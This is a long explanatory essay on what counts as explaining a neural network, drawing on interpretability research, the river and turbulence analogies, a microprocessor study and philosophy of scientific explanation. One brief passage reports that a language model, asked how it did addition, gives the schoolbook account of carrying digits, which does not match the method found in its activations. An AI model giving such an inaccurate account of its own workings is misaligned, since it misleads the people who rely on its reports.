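# What counts as an explanation of a neural network's behaviour, and whether the line between understood and not understood can be drawn precisely

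## What is known about a trained neural network, and what is said not to be understood?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The input numbers may represent the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question, and the output numbers may represent the label "dog" or the next word of an answer. Engineers choose the arithmetic steps, and an automatic procedure called training uses examples to set the many numbers those steps depend on. Engineers therefore do not write the rules by which a network tells dogs from cats. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are made this way.

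Training adjusts numbers called the network's parameters, or weights. A single unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant (also a parameter), and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. With weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0.5, the inputs 3 and 1 give 5.5, while the inputs 1 and 3 give zero. These outputs are activations, the intermediate numbers that the network produces while it processes an input. Activations change with the input, while the parameters stay fixed once training is finished. A layer is a row of such units, and a deep network is a stack of layers, each taking the previous layer's activations as its input. In matrix notation, a layer computes σ(Wx + b), where x is the list of incoming numbers, W the table of weights, b the list of constants and σ the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero.

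Most language models are transformers, a design whose layers also contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. Each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers for each position, so the final list is a sum of contributions from all the components. This additive layout makes transformers easier to separate into parts than they might otherwise have been, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks.

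A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the training objective is to put a high probability on the token that in fact came next. The parameters start out random. After each attempt a program works out in which direction to shift each one so that the right token would have been slightly more probable, and shifts it a little. This is gradient descent, and it fits on one line:

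θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L(θ(old))

Here θ is the full set of parameters, L is the error on the training data, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η is the step size. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), a large model may have billions or trillions of parameters and go through trillions of rounds of prediction. To produce text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the result.

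### Looking inside

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to find mechanisms inside trained networks, meaning parts whose activities and organisation together produce a behaviour. Barez and colleagues require work described as mechanistic interpretability to study a network's internals and to make causal claims based on interventions, in which a researcher changes one internal part and observes what follows.

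In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, recalls some early successes in interpreting single units of image networks, such as a unit that detected cars by the wheels underneath them. In language models, most units respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns spread over many activations that represent a concept, such as a topic or a number. Barez and colleagues call a pattern a feature only if its strength both predicts the presence of the concept and affects how the model handles it.

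A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that approximates activations as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned set. If h is the vector of activations, then h ≈ Dz, where D contains the learned patterns and z gives the amount of each one. Training penalises both the error of the approximation and the total size of the entries in z, and the second penalty pushes most entries to zero. Researchers then label each pattern by looking at the inputs that activate it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that other sets of patterns are possible.

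A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that is said to carry out one task. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin".

Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and guesses that even a small model may contain a billion or more. If there are a billion, the features found so far are about three per cent of the total, but nobody has a way to count the ones the tool has missed.

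### Where Gyges puts the boundary

In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, the blogger SE Gyges tries to separate what is known about neural networks from what is not. Gyges argues that people must understand the architecture (which matrices are used and how they are stacked), the training method and the objective, because somebody had to write them as code for the network to exist. Most of what training produces, however, falls outside what Gyges considers understood. Calling it "just statistics" is correct but uninformative, just as knowing that rivers are water tells you little about a particular river.

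Gyges's example is a poem about bees in trochaic hexameter, which Claude wrote on request. Some of this is easy to explain. The poem has that metre because Gyges asked for it, and the model can write about bees because its training data contains plenty of writing about them. But Gyges cannot say how the matrices cause this poem, and reading the training code would not have revealed it beforehand. Each word depends on every word of the request, the words of the poem so far, a small random factor and the exact values of millions or billions of parameters. A computer can trace all of that, but a summary of the trace tends to be either uninformative or still too long to take in.

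Researchers have reverse-engineered a few components of trained networks. Anthropic's researchers found a feature that was active when Claude was discussing the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they held it at a high value, the model brought up the bridge whether or not it made sense to. Language models also seem to do addition by placing numbers on a circle or helix and rotating. If a user asks how the model got its sum, it outputs the schoolbook account of carrying digits, which does not match what researchers found in its activations. Gyges thinks people can explain a few such components as precisely as they can explain a can opener, but very little else. Gyges also expects that some future systems will have no explanation smaller than the system itself.

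As a rough map this is useful, but its account of the recipe needs two corrections.

 

The later stage of training, which turns a text predictor into a chatbot, involves more than Gyges describes. Gyges treats it as more autocompletion on politer data, but the cognitive scientist Sean Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, lists other methods, including feedback from people and incentives for working through hard problems step by step. Rewarding a model for a good answer is different from training it to continue a given text. Still, engineers wrote those procedures down too, so they are also part of what is understood.

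A more serious difficulty with Gyges's claim that people understand the recipe is that they know what to do but understand much less about why it works. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, agree that nothing about the learning process is hidden: the architecture, data, task and learning rule are all explicit, and researchers can record every weight and gradient. But they also hold that no unified scientific framework explains why training works as well as it does, and that engineers found most of their methods by trial and error. They think the obstacle is the complexity of the process. A person can therefore know exactly what gradient descent does at each step without having a good account of why many such steps produce a network that writes passable verse.

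Even so, I think people know more about the recipe for a network than about the trained network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, drew the same contrast between under 100 lines of code and the millions of weights that training produces. They also suggested that they would change their minds about the trained network if there were a language in which someone could write a powerful network directly, without training it.

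### "We know exactly" and "nobody understands"

Public argument is blunter. Matt Welsh claimed in Communications of the ACM that nobody actually understands large AI models. Robin K. Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, replied in the same magazine in 2023 that "we know exactly how deep learning works" and that the supposed black box is a white one. In 2025, the news site Axios, in *Behind the Curtain*, called it an indisputable truth that the companies building language models don't know exactly why or how the models work.

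Three arguments appeal to full specification, a complete statement of a system's parts and rules from which its behaviour could in principle be computed. Hill points to the working program, in which all the connections can be read. Anatol Wegner's *The 'Black Box'* (2025), a dialogue in which Wegner asks the questions and ChatGPT answers them, argues that a network with given weights is an exactly defined function, and that a function is whatever its definition makes it, leaving nothing to be puzzled by. Peter McCluskey wrote on his blog, Bayesian Investor, in 2017 that anyone can write out a network's choice as a formula that begins 0.79316*x + 0.020733*(…) and goes on for 20 or 1,000 more terms.

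People who say that nobody understands neural networks rarely deny any of this. Amodei writes that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He explains that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chooses certain words over others, or why it sometimes makes a mistake. Lillicrap and Kording explicitly acknowledge that they have a complete description of the network, but add that neither they nor anyone they know feels able to say how it tells a cat from a dog.

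Because a trained network is fully specified, an engineer with its weights and input can replay its every step exactly. This refutes one version of the claim that networks are not understood. A Guardian editorial of New Year's Day 2019, which *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) reproduces in part, said that investigators can in theory reconstruct every step that led to an airliner crash, whereas with a network it is "quite impossible to reconstruct the process" behind its conclusions. The editorial has the comparison backwards, since no crash investigator has ever reconstructed an accident that exactly.

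Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "understood" means. Eryk Salvaggio (2025) comes close to showing this in *The Black Box Myth*, where he insists that "we know how LLMs work" and accuses the industry of cultivating mystery, but then accepts that Amodei is accurate about the inner workings of connected neurons. His complaint is mainly that companies keep their training data and instructions secret, which is a problem of disclosure, not science.

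Hill has a stronger argument, which is that the demand for more explanation is a mistake because a network that recognises dogs need not contain anything corresponding to "wet nose" or any other feature people would pick out. This is a fair warning, and Barez and colleagues also allow that a network may have concepts with no natural human description. But it isn't a good reason to stop looking for features people can recognise, because researchers have found some, including car detectors and a Golden Gate Bridge feature that visibly changed the model's output. How much of a network consists of such features is still an open question, and Hill may be right about most of it.

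### Four things "understood" can mean

Gyges's bee poem is a convenient case for pulling the meanings apart.

Understanding a neural network might mean being able to build it. Anthropic's engineers can do this in the sense that they can repeat the training process and get another model that writes poems, but they could not have chosen the weights themselves. Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, compared this in Quanta Magazine to growing tomatoes, where you plant the seed, water and weed, and still don't know how the plant works.

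Computing a network's output requires neither skill at building networks nor any idea of what their numbers stand for. Someone who has the weights, the request and the random numbers used to pick tokens can reproduce the poem word for word. Trott observes that anybody can do this with open-weight models, and presumably the company's staff can with closed ones.

How well we can predict what the system will do without running it depends heavily on how much detail we want. Anyone could have predicted that the poem would mention bees, but nobody could have predicted its third line. Simon and colleagues describe simple empirical laws that capture the overall test performance of networks without any knowledge of particular circuits. Coarse predictions like these can therefore be quite good even when we don't know what happens inside the network.

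Last, a person may want to say why the system behaves as it does, such as what in the network brought clover into the poem and what the output would have been if that part had been different. According to Trott, people lack both a thorough account of why training on next-word prediction should produce abilities that nobody trained for and an account of how the finished weights carry out those abilities. Asking the model is not a reliable way to learn how the weights do this, as the addition case shows.

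Given these distinctions, Hill and Wegner are right that people can compute what a network does, and Amodei is right that people mostly cannot say why it does it. Gyges's division between known and unknown also needs a slight revision, since the trained network counts as known if someone only wants its output, and the training recipe is partly unknown to anyone who wants to know why it works.

What remains is to say what an answer to the "why" would have to contain. McCluskey suspected that people want several things from an explanation at once, such as ordinary language, no arbitrary-looking numbers and a length that fits in working memory, without asking whether any one account could deliver them all. Barez and colleagues, nine years later, still list the meaning of "mechanistically understand" among the field's open problems. And the Golden Gate feature makes trouble for any simple division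 into known and unknown. Researchers know what activates it and what happens when they turn it up, but that is not yet an account of how the rest of the network computes it or uses it. There are then two questions to settle:

1. What counts as an explanation of a network's behaviour?
2. Is there a sharp line between the behaviour that people can explain and the behaviour that they cannot?

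## Why does knowing the laws of rivers and electricity not tell us what a given river or circuit will do?

Gyges pairs the remark about rivers with one about electricity, saying that a neural network is "just statistics" in the same way that it is "just electricity". Rivers and circuits are hard to predict for different reasons, and only some of those reasons apply to neural networks, so the comparison needs checking.

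### What the flow equations leave open

Water in a river obeys the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to every small parcel of fluid. For water, whose density hardly changes, they are:

ρ(∂v/∂t + (v·∇)v) = −∇p − ρ∇φ + η∇²v

∇·v = 0

Here v is the velocity at each place and time, ρ the density, p the pressure, φ the potential energy per unit mass due to gravity, and η the viscosity, or thickness, of the fluid. The left side of the first equation is mass times acceleration for a unit volume of water. The right side is the sum of the forces on it from pressure, gravity and friction with the water next to it. The second equation means that as much water enters any small region as leaves it. The term (v·∇)v, which arises because moving water carries its own motion along with it, causes most of the difficulty in solving these equations. Doubling the velocity quadruples this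 term, so we cannot build a complicated flow by adding simple ones together.

The Navier–Stokes equations hold for both the Amazon and a gutter. To calculate a particular flow, someone also has to supply the shape of the bed and banks, the water arriving from upstream, and the initial velocity at every point. *On the morphodynamics of a wide class of large-scale meandering rivers* (2022) describes computer simulations for which the researchers had to choose the shape and sharpness of the bends, the ratio of width to depth, and the ratio of depth to the size of the grains on the bed. They made most of their rivers 100 metres wide and 3.3 metres deep. A real river's width and bends result from past floods, the rock it runs over and the sediment it has dropped, and none of that history is in the equations.

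Even with all of this supplied, the flow can take very different forms. Richard Feynman gave an example in his 1964 physics lectures, in the chapter after *The Flow of Dry Water*. When a fluid flows past a long cylinder, the pattern depends only on the Reynolds number, ρVD/η, where ρ is the fluid's density, V its speed, η its viscosity and D the cylinder's diameter. The equation stays the same as this number changes, but the flow does not. Below 1, the fluid moves smoothly around the cylinder. Between about 10 and 30, a pair of vortices sits behind it. Above 40, vortices break away alternately from each side and drift downstream. At several hundred, a thin layer near the surface becomes irregular. Above roughly 100,000, the irregular region reaches the point where the flow leaves the cylinder, and the drag suddenly drops.

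A river two metres deep that moves at one metre per second has a Reynolds number of about two million, if depth takes the place of diameter. Its flow is turbulent, meaning it is full of irregular swirls of many sizes.

### Why nobody can forecast an eddy

Many systems with exact laws are sensitive to initial conditions, so that two nearly identical starting states soon lead to quite different ones. In ordinary chaos a small error δ grows roughly as δe^(λt), where λ is a rate that belongs to the system. A forecast is useless once the error reaches some size Δ, which happens at:

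T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely therefore extends the useful forecast by only 2.3/λ, and each further tenfold improvement adds the same amount.

In turbulence it may run out. The argument goes back to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. An eddy of size ℓ whose water moves at speed u turns over in a time of about ℓ/u, and an error in small eddies needs about one such turnover to spoil the eddies twice their size. Small eddies turn over faster than large ones. In the standard theory of turbulence, halving the size of an eddy multiplies its turnover time by about 0.63. If τ is the turnover time of the largest eddies, an error that starts in extremely small ones reaches the largest after about:

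τ(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) ≈ 2.7τ

Better instruments only move the starting error further down this series, where the terms are nearly zero, so they barely extend the forecast. If an eddy is two metres across and its water moves at 20 centimetres per second, it turns over in ten seconds, and on this reasoning nobody could forecast it more than about half a minute ahead.

The starting error can be as small as the random jostling of molecules. *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (2024) reports that, in calculations, the effects of this noise reached the largest scales within a few turnover times, and weakening the noise did not delay them. The calculations used a simplified model of turbulence, and the result is still only presumed to extend to real fluids, but the paper concludes that air near the ground behaves this way at scales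 from about the size of a coffee mug upwards. *Designing turbulence through hierarchies* (2026) describes a similar effect in a chain whose links move at different scales. Two copies that started in the same state and differed only in their thermal noise stayed alike at the large scales for a while, but the difference then spread up the chain until the copies differed at every scale.

### Mean speeds and meanders

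None of this stops engineers from predicting how fast a river flows. They commonly use a formula that bears the name of the nineteenth-century engineer Robert Manning:

v = (1/n) R^(2/3) S^(1/2)

Here v is the mean speed in metres per second, S is the slope, and n measures the roughness of the channel. R is the hydraulic radius, the area of the river's cross-section divided by the length of bed and bank that the water touches. In a wide river it is close to the depth. With n = 0.03, R = 2 metres and S = 0.0005, a drop of half a metre per kilometre, R^(2/3) is 1.587 and S^(1/2) is 0.02236, so the mean speed is about 1.18 metres per second. This short calculation doesn't describe any single eddy.

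These figures are realistic. When Salt Creek at Roca, Nebraska, flooded in May 1954, its hydraulic radius was 1.8 to 2.0 metres, its water surface fell by about 0.56 metres per kilometre, and its mean speed was 1.05 to 1.14 metres per second (Barnes, 1967, *Roughness Characteristics of Natural Channels*). These measurements can't test the formula, because Barnes calculated n = 0.030 for Salt Creek from the same flood.

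Barnes gives figures for the Rio Chama in New Mexico on two dates ten days apart in 1950. On the first date n was 0.032, and on the second, when the river carried about a third less water, it was 0.036. An engineer who used the first value of n to calculate the river's speed on the second date would have overestimated it by about 12 per cent.

An error of that size is typical. Barnes calls the choice of n "chiefly an art", which engineers learn by looking at many channels, and reports that trained engineers usually get within 15 per cent of the right value. In the worked example, an error of up to 15 per cent puts the speed anywhere between 1.03 and 1.39 metres per second. The choice takes judgement because n has to represent the effect of every boulder, bush and irregularity on the bed. It can do so because the eddies average out. Barnes restricts the formula to turbulent flow in rough channels,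 so it applies only where there is the turbulence that makes single eddies impossible to forecast.

The shape of rivers has regularities too. The meander wavelength, which is the distance from one bend to the next on the same side, is about eleven times the width of the channel. *Fundamentals of Fluvial Geomorphology and Channel Processes* gives the relation as L = 10.9w^1.01, where L is the wavelength and w is the width, so a channel 30 metres wide usually has a wavelength of somewhat over 300 metres. *River meanders and channel size* (Williams, 1986) derived 40 relations of this kind from data on 194 sites in various countries, most of them with correlations between 0.95 and 0.99. *Resolving the era of river-forming climates on Mars using stratigraphic logs* (2017) found wavelengths of about ten widths in the deposits of ancient Martian rivers, so the ratio seems to hold there too.

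People could use this relation long before they could explain it. In *River meanders*, Leopold and Wolman (1960) wrote that no general theory of meanders was yet satisfactory, and doubted that a single theory would cover them all. Someone who knew only the ratio could have predicted the spacing of bends on a river they had never seen, without being able to explain why rivers bend.

### From two resistors to a processor

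Electricity has cases that are much easier than any river. Suppose a 9-volt battery drives current through two resistors in a row, one of 1,000 ohms and one of 2,000 ohms. The voltage across a resistor is the current times the resistance, and the two voltages have to add up to 9:

9 = I × 1,000 + I × 2,000

The current I is therefore 0.003 amperes, and the voltages are 3 and 6 volts. Replacing the second resistor with a 5,000-ohm one reduces the current to 0.0015 amperes and changes the voltages to 1.5 and 7.5 volts. With a little practice, people can work out the voltages without the equation, because the battery's voltage divides in proportion to the resistances.

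Even here, "resistance" is a convenient summary of what happens inside the material. In a passage Quotewise reproduces, Feynman says that ideas such as resistance and capacitance are very useful for getting a feel for how a system will behave, but that none is accurate in all situations and only the differential equations give the laws precisely.

A computer processor, which is made of transistors that switch one another on and off, obeys the same electrical laws as the two resistors. We can't predict what it will do from a complete wiring diagram alone, because that also depends on the program in its memory. The chip in an old Atari games console could run Donkey Kong or Space Invaders with the same wiring. A neural network's architecture is roughly like the wiring and its weights are roughly like the program, since the same code can write poems with one set of weights and play chess with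 another.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the methods of their own field on the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s. Neuroscientists often hope that enough data will reveal how the brain works, but they have no known answer to check their conclusions against. They can check conclusions about the processor because its workings are already known. Another team had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and traced the wiring of its 3,510 transistors, then used this to write a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording ran three games on the simulator, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, for ten simulated seconds each, and analysed the records as if they had come from a brain.

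In one experiment, Jonas and Kording damaged the chip one transistor at a time, much as a neurologist studies patients with brain injuries. They forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. For 1,560 transistors all three games failed, for 200 two failed, for 186 only one failed, and for 1,565 the damage made no difference. (These counts add up to one more than the chip's total.) The transistors belong to simple devices such as adders, and a game fails if its opening steps happen to need the broken one. Jonas and Kording knew this, but a careless reader of the results might conclude that some of the 186 were specific to Donkey Kong, one of the games.

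Brown (2014) had imagined nearly the same mistake in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. In the story, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, finds what damage those with faulty displays share, and concludes that the video card is necessary for video. The conclusion is true, but it hardly explains how a computer works.

The other methods also found real patterns that were easy to misread. A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of those shown was directly involved in brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the rhythms were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers in use, affect the accumulator,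 which collects results, but it missed the reverse influence when the chip ran Pitfall. When the researchers compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These matches were real but did not help explain how the chip processes information.

Students of electrical engineering learn how a processor does arithmetic. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from its registers to an arithmetic unit, which contains one-bit adders. Each adder takes two binary digits and a carry, outputs 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and passes on a carry if at least two of them are. A row of eight adders can add two bytes. The adders are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Someone who knows this can predict, without following any transistor,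 that the chip will add 25 and 17 to get 42, and can also predict what will go wrong if one of the adders breaks.

Jonas and Kording admit several limits to their study. A processor is not a brain, and they warn against generalising from one to the other. They deliberately used standard methods naively, and they watched only three games, none of which got beyond starting up. The damage experiments would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, and they could have searched for adders if they had known to look for them. The study shows that these particular methods did not find an explanation that everyone knew to exist, even with a complete wiring diagram, a complete record and thousands of experiments.

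Some systems may not have an explanation of that kind. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, a commentary on the study, points out that the brain may not divide into a hierarchy of modules as a processor does. The same doubt applies to a trained network such as a language model, because nobody put named parts into its weights the way the chip's designers put in adders.

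### Dirac's criterion

The physicist Paul Dirac's test for understanding an equation, as opposed to merely being able to use it, was whether he could figure out the characteristics of its solution "without actually solving it". Feynman reported this test in a passage that the blog post *physics by seat of pants* (2009) reproduces. He says there that understanding the equations mathematically does not lead to understanding physics "inside out". In another version, on Today in Science History, Dirac speaks of predicting the properties of the solutions.

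A leaking water tank is an example. *The Flow of Dry Water* shows that p/ρ + v²/2 + φ stays the same along a streamline in a steady, frictionless flow, a form of the conservation of energy. Water running out of a small hole at a depth h below the surface therefore has a speed of √(2gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At a depth of one metre, that is about 4.4 metres per second. We can find this speed without calculating how the water moves inside the tank. The two resistors meet Dirac's standard in the same way, and so does the processor for anyone who knows about adders.

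Rivers are a less clear case. Engineers can predict a river's mean speed without solving the Navier–Stokes equations, but they use a number obtained by measuring rivers. Leopold and Wolman likewise measured the spacing of meanders rather than deriving it. Dirac asked for something harder, to see what the solutions are like by looking at the equation.

Feynman thought that physicists mostly could not tell from the equations how water would flow. His example was oil between an inner and an outer cylinder. When the inner cylinder turns fast enough, the oil breaks up into horizontal bands. At higher speeds the bands become wavy, and the waves travel around at up to a third of the speed of the inner cylinder. "And no one knows why!" he told his students. If the outer cylinder turns the other way, the oil forms a spiral like a barber's pole. All of this is in the Navier–Stokes equations, and Feynman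 saw no reason to think they were missing a term, but people found the patterns by experiment. He also pointed out that physicists' equations for the sun, as a ball of hydrogen, described a sun without sunspots. He hoped that people would one day find a method of understanding the "qualitative content" of equations.

He also warned that a small omission can ruin a prediction. Viscosity matters less and less as the Reynolds number rises, but even a very fast flow looks nothing like the flow of a fluid with no viscosity, because the velocity changes so sharply near a solid surface that friction still counts there. The mathematician John von Neumann said that people who left out viscosity were studying "dry water". Simplifying a network to explain it carries a similar risk, since a part that contributes little on average may still determine what happens in some cases.

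Dirac's criterion fits neural networks well, because it takes the equation as given and concerns what else people have. Gyges says that people find out most things about a trained network by running it, through trial and error, which is the step Dirac wanted to be able to skip. The criterion also allows for degrees, since a person may foresee some characteristics of a solution but not others. However, it may be somewhat too strict about method. In an Omni magazine interview, excerpted in *What comes first, the equation or the explanation?* (a discussion on a physics mailing list), Feynman suggested that Dirac had perhaps exaggerated, and that people may need the experience of solving equations before they understand them. Researchers who run a network thousands of times may be gaining similar experience.

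The criterion leaves out one thing that people usually want from an explanation, which is the cause.

### Where the comparison fails

A network is much easier to measure than a river. Barnes's surveyors described each stretch of river with between 2 and 17 cross-sections, and they generally sampled the bed several years after the flood in question. An engineer with a network's weights has the exact value of every one, so nobody can blame a wrong forecast on missing measurements, as a river forecaster can blame unmeasured boulders. The engineer still faces the difficulty Feynman described, of having the equation and not seeing what follows from it. Gyges's river is therefore a slightly misleading picture, because much of what people don't know about a river is the physical state of its bed.

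Networks can also be run again. Nobody can rerun the May 1954 flood on Salt Creek with one boulder moved, but a researcher can give a model the same request and the same random numbers, change one activation, and compare the two outputs. When a model writes a poem, a different random choice in the first line can change everything after it, but those choices are recorded, unlike the molecular noise in a river. Jonas and Kording could also repeat and alter everything in the processor, but this helped them less than knowing about adders would have.

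Training selected the network for a task, whereas no one selected a river for anything, so the network's answers can be mistakes in a way that an eddy cannot. The task also gives researchers some idea of what to look for. In Gyges's example, a model learns to continue an argument between Alice and Bob. To predict what each will say next, it has to keep track of who they are and what they think, so researchers can reasonably look for something inside it that does so. They have no comparable way to guess what is in a river. This reasoning has limits, because selection for a task also leaves by-products, like the rhythms in the chip, and there may be many ways to do the same task.

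The largest difference is in what people want to know. A flood engineer needs the mean speed and height of the water, not the motion of each eddy. For networks, the counterparts to Manning's formula are the empirical laws of overall performance that Simon and colleagues describe, and researchers are also working on ways to estimate a network's average output. An average may be enough for a spam filter. But people read a language model's answers one at a time, and if it gives one patient the wrong dose of a medicine, giving other patients the right dose doesn't correct the error.

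## Is a complete record of the computation already an explanation?

The whole computation of a network with ten parameters fits in a short table. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) includes one such network in *AlgZoo*, its collection of very small networks for testing methods of explanation. This network reads two numbers, one after the other, and marks the position of the smaller. ARC's researchers chose its weights by hand after studying a trained network of the same size that makes rare mistakes.

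### Ten parameters and two runs

The network has two units, so its activations at each step are a pair of numbers, h. It is a recurrent network, which means that it uses the same weights each time it reads a number:

h1 = σ(W_hi x0)

h2 = σ(W_hh h1 + W_hi x1)

outputs = W_oh h2

Here x0 and x1 are the first and second numbers, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero, as before. The ten weights are all 1 or −1:

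W_hi = (1, −1)

W_hh = ((−1, 1), (1, −1))

W_oh = ((1, −1), (−1, 1))

Multiplying by W_hi turns a number x into the pair (x, −x). W_hh turns a pair (a, b) into (b − a, a − b), and W_oh turns it into (a − b, b − a).

| Step | Input (3, 1) | Input (1, 3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First number times W_hi | (3, −3) | (1, −1) |
| h1, with negatives set to zero | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| h1 times W_hh | (−3, 3) | (−1, 1) |
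| Second number times W_hi, added | (−2, 2) | (2, −2) |
| h2, with negatives set to zero | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Outputs | (−2, 2) | (2, −2) |

The network's answer is the position of the larger output, which is the second for (3, 1) and the first for (1, 3), so both answers are right. The table, together with the weights and the three equations, is a complete record of the two runs.

A few lines of algebra cover every other run as well. After the first number, the units hold σ(x0) and σ(−x0). One of these is zero, and whatever the sign of x0, the first minus the second is x0. W_hh uses the two units only through this difference, so it passes on (−x0, x0). Adding (x1, −x1) gives (x1 − x0, x0 − x1), and setting negatives to zero gives h2 = (σ(x1 − x0), σ(x0 − x1)). W_oh then takes the difference between the units again, so the outputs are:

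x1 − x0 and x0 − x1

The first output is larger exactly when x0 is smaller than x1. If x0 and x1 are equal, both outputs are zero and the network marks neither.

Someone who knows this can tell, without running the network, that (812, 790) will give (−22, 22), which is what Dirac asked for. They also know that the network is right about every unequal pair. A million correct runs would be good evidence for that, but would not rule out a mistake on the next pair. They can also see what σ is for, because without it the units would hold x0 and −x0, their difference would be 2x0, and the network would compare the second number with twice the first. It would then wrongly mark the 5 in (3, 5).

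### The argument for the record

All of this follows from the ten weights and the three equations, so it is fair to ask whether the algebra has explained anything that the record had not. Someone who agrees with Wegner that a network is just an exactly defined function could argue as follows:

1. The record lists every input, weight and activation that had a part in producing the output, and the operations that connect them.
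2. The output follows from these with certainty.
3. If a list includes everything that had a part in producing an outcome, and the outcome follows from it, then the list is a full explanation of the outcome.
4. The record is therefore a full explanation of the output.

The first two premises are true of the network as a piece of mathematics. The third is a claim about explanation in general, and philosophers of science have argued about such claims since the 1940s.

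In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim defended an account of explanation close to the view that a complete record is enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, they held that an explanation is a deductive argument whose conclusion describes the thing to be explained. Its premises must be true, and they must include at least one law of nature that the argument needs. An astronomer who deduces the future position of Mars from Newton's laws and from present positions, masses and velocities meets these conditions. For Hempel, such an argument explains an event by showing that it was to be expected.

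The record technically satisfies this account, because its premises are true and the output follows from them, with the three equations serving as the law. A definition of "law of nature" strict enough to exclude these equations because ARC made them up might also exclude Mendel's law of segregation, which biologists use to explain things even though it has known exceptions.

When a language model chooses words at random, the record of its computation can include the random numbers, and then even an unlikely word follows with certainty. Hempel and the philosopher Wesley Salmon disagreed about how to explain chance events, but their disagreement therefore hardly matters for a language model. Hempel thought that a statistical law explains an event only if it makes the event very probable, while Salmon held that where chance is real, people understand the unlikely outcomes as well as the likely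 ones.

The standard counterexample to Hempel's account is a flagpole. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow, and we can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height and the way light travels. We can deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length just as well, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is ten metres tall. The same problem arises with the network. We can deduce that the first input was 3 from the second input, 1, and the first output, −2, but the output doesn't explain the input.

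Salmon's own example concerns relevance. No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, and John Jones takes them regularly. It follows that he will not become pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. Similarly, whenever ARC's network reads a whole number and then a smaller one, it marks the second position. Its answer for (3, 1) follows from this, but it makes no difference that 3 is a whole number.

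The flagpole case isn't a problem for the record itself, because a record lists the steps in the order they happened. Relevance is more of a problem. In the run on (3, 1), four of the ten weights were multiplied by zero, namely the second column of W_hh and the first column of W_oh. They could have had any values without changing the output. The record lists them with the six that mattered and doesn't distinguish between them.

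### Causes and what-if questions

Salmon came to think that an explanation has to trace the causal processes that lead to an event. He recognised a causal process by its ability to carry a mark. A scuffed baseball stays scuffed as it flies, but if someone distorts a moving shadow at one spot, the shadow soon returns to its old shape. The numbers in the network carry marks in this sense. If the first input is 3.5 instead of 3, the change travels through both steps and the outputs become (−2.5, 2.5). The record traces every such process, so Salmon's account seems to support calling it an explanation.

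Christopher Hitchcock showed that a causal process can include details that don't explain its outcome. A cue stick gives a billiard ball momentum and also leaves chalk on it. The ball carries both across the table, but when it hits a second ball, only the momentum explains where that ball goes. Similarly, a computer running ARC's network stores each number at some address in its memory. A full trace of the machine would include these addresses, which are part of the causal process but irrelevant to the network's answer.

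The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related difficulty about gases. A trace of all 6 × 10^23 molecules in a container of expanding gas would leave out the fact that a huge number of other paths would have led to the same final pressure. In the network, the inputs (4, 2) also produce (−2, 2), through different activations. Someone comparing the two records might notice that the two inputs differ by 2 in both cases, but neither record alone shows that this difference determined the output.

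James Woodward's account deals with relevance directly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) presents it, one thing causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second without affecting it by any other route. Explaining an outcome requires a generalisation that also answers what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", about how the outcome would have differed if its causes had been different. The pills fail this test, because Jones would not have become pregnant without them either.

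The network shows why interventions are useful. When it reads 3, its units hold (3, 0), whose sum and difference are both 3. The two are equal for every positive input, so observing the network on such inputs can't reveal which one the next step uses. Suppose a researcher sets the second unit to 1 before the network reads the second number, which is again 1. The difference is now 2 and the sum is 4. If the network used the sum, its first output would be 1 − 4 = −3. Instead, W_hh turns (3, 1) into (−2, 2), and adding (1, −1) gives outputs of (−1, 1). These are the outputs the network would give if the first input had been 2, so it uses the difference.

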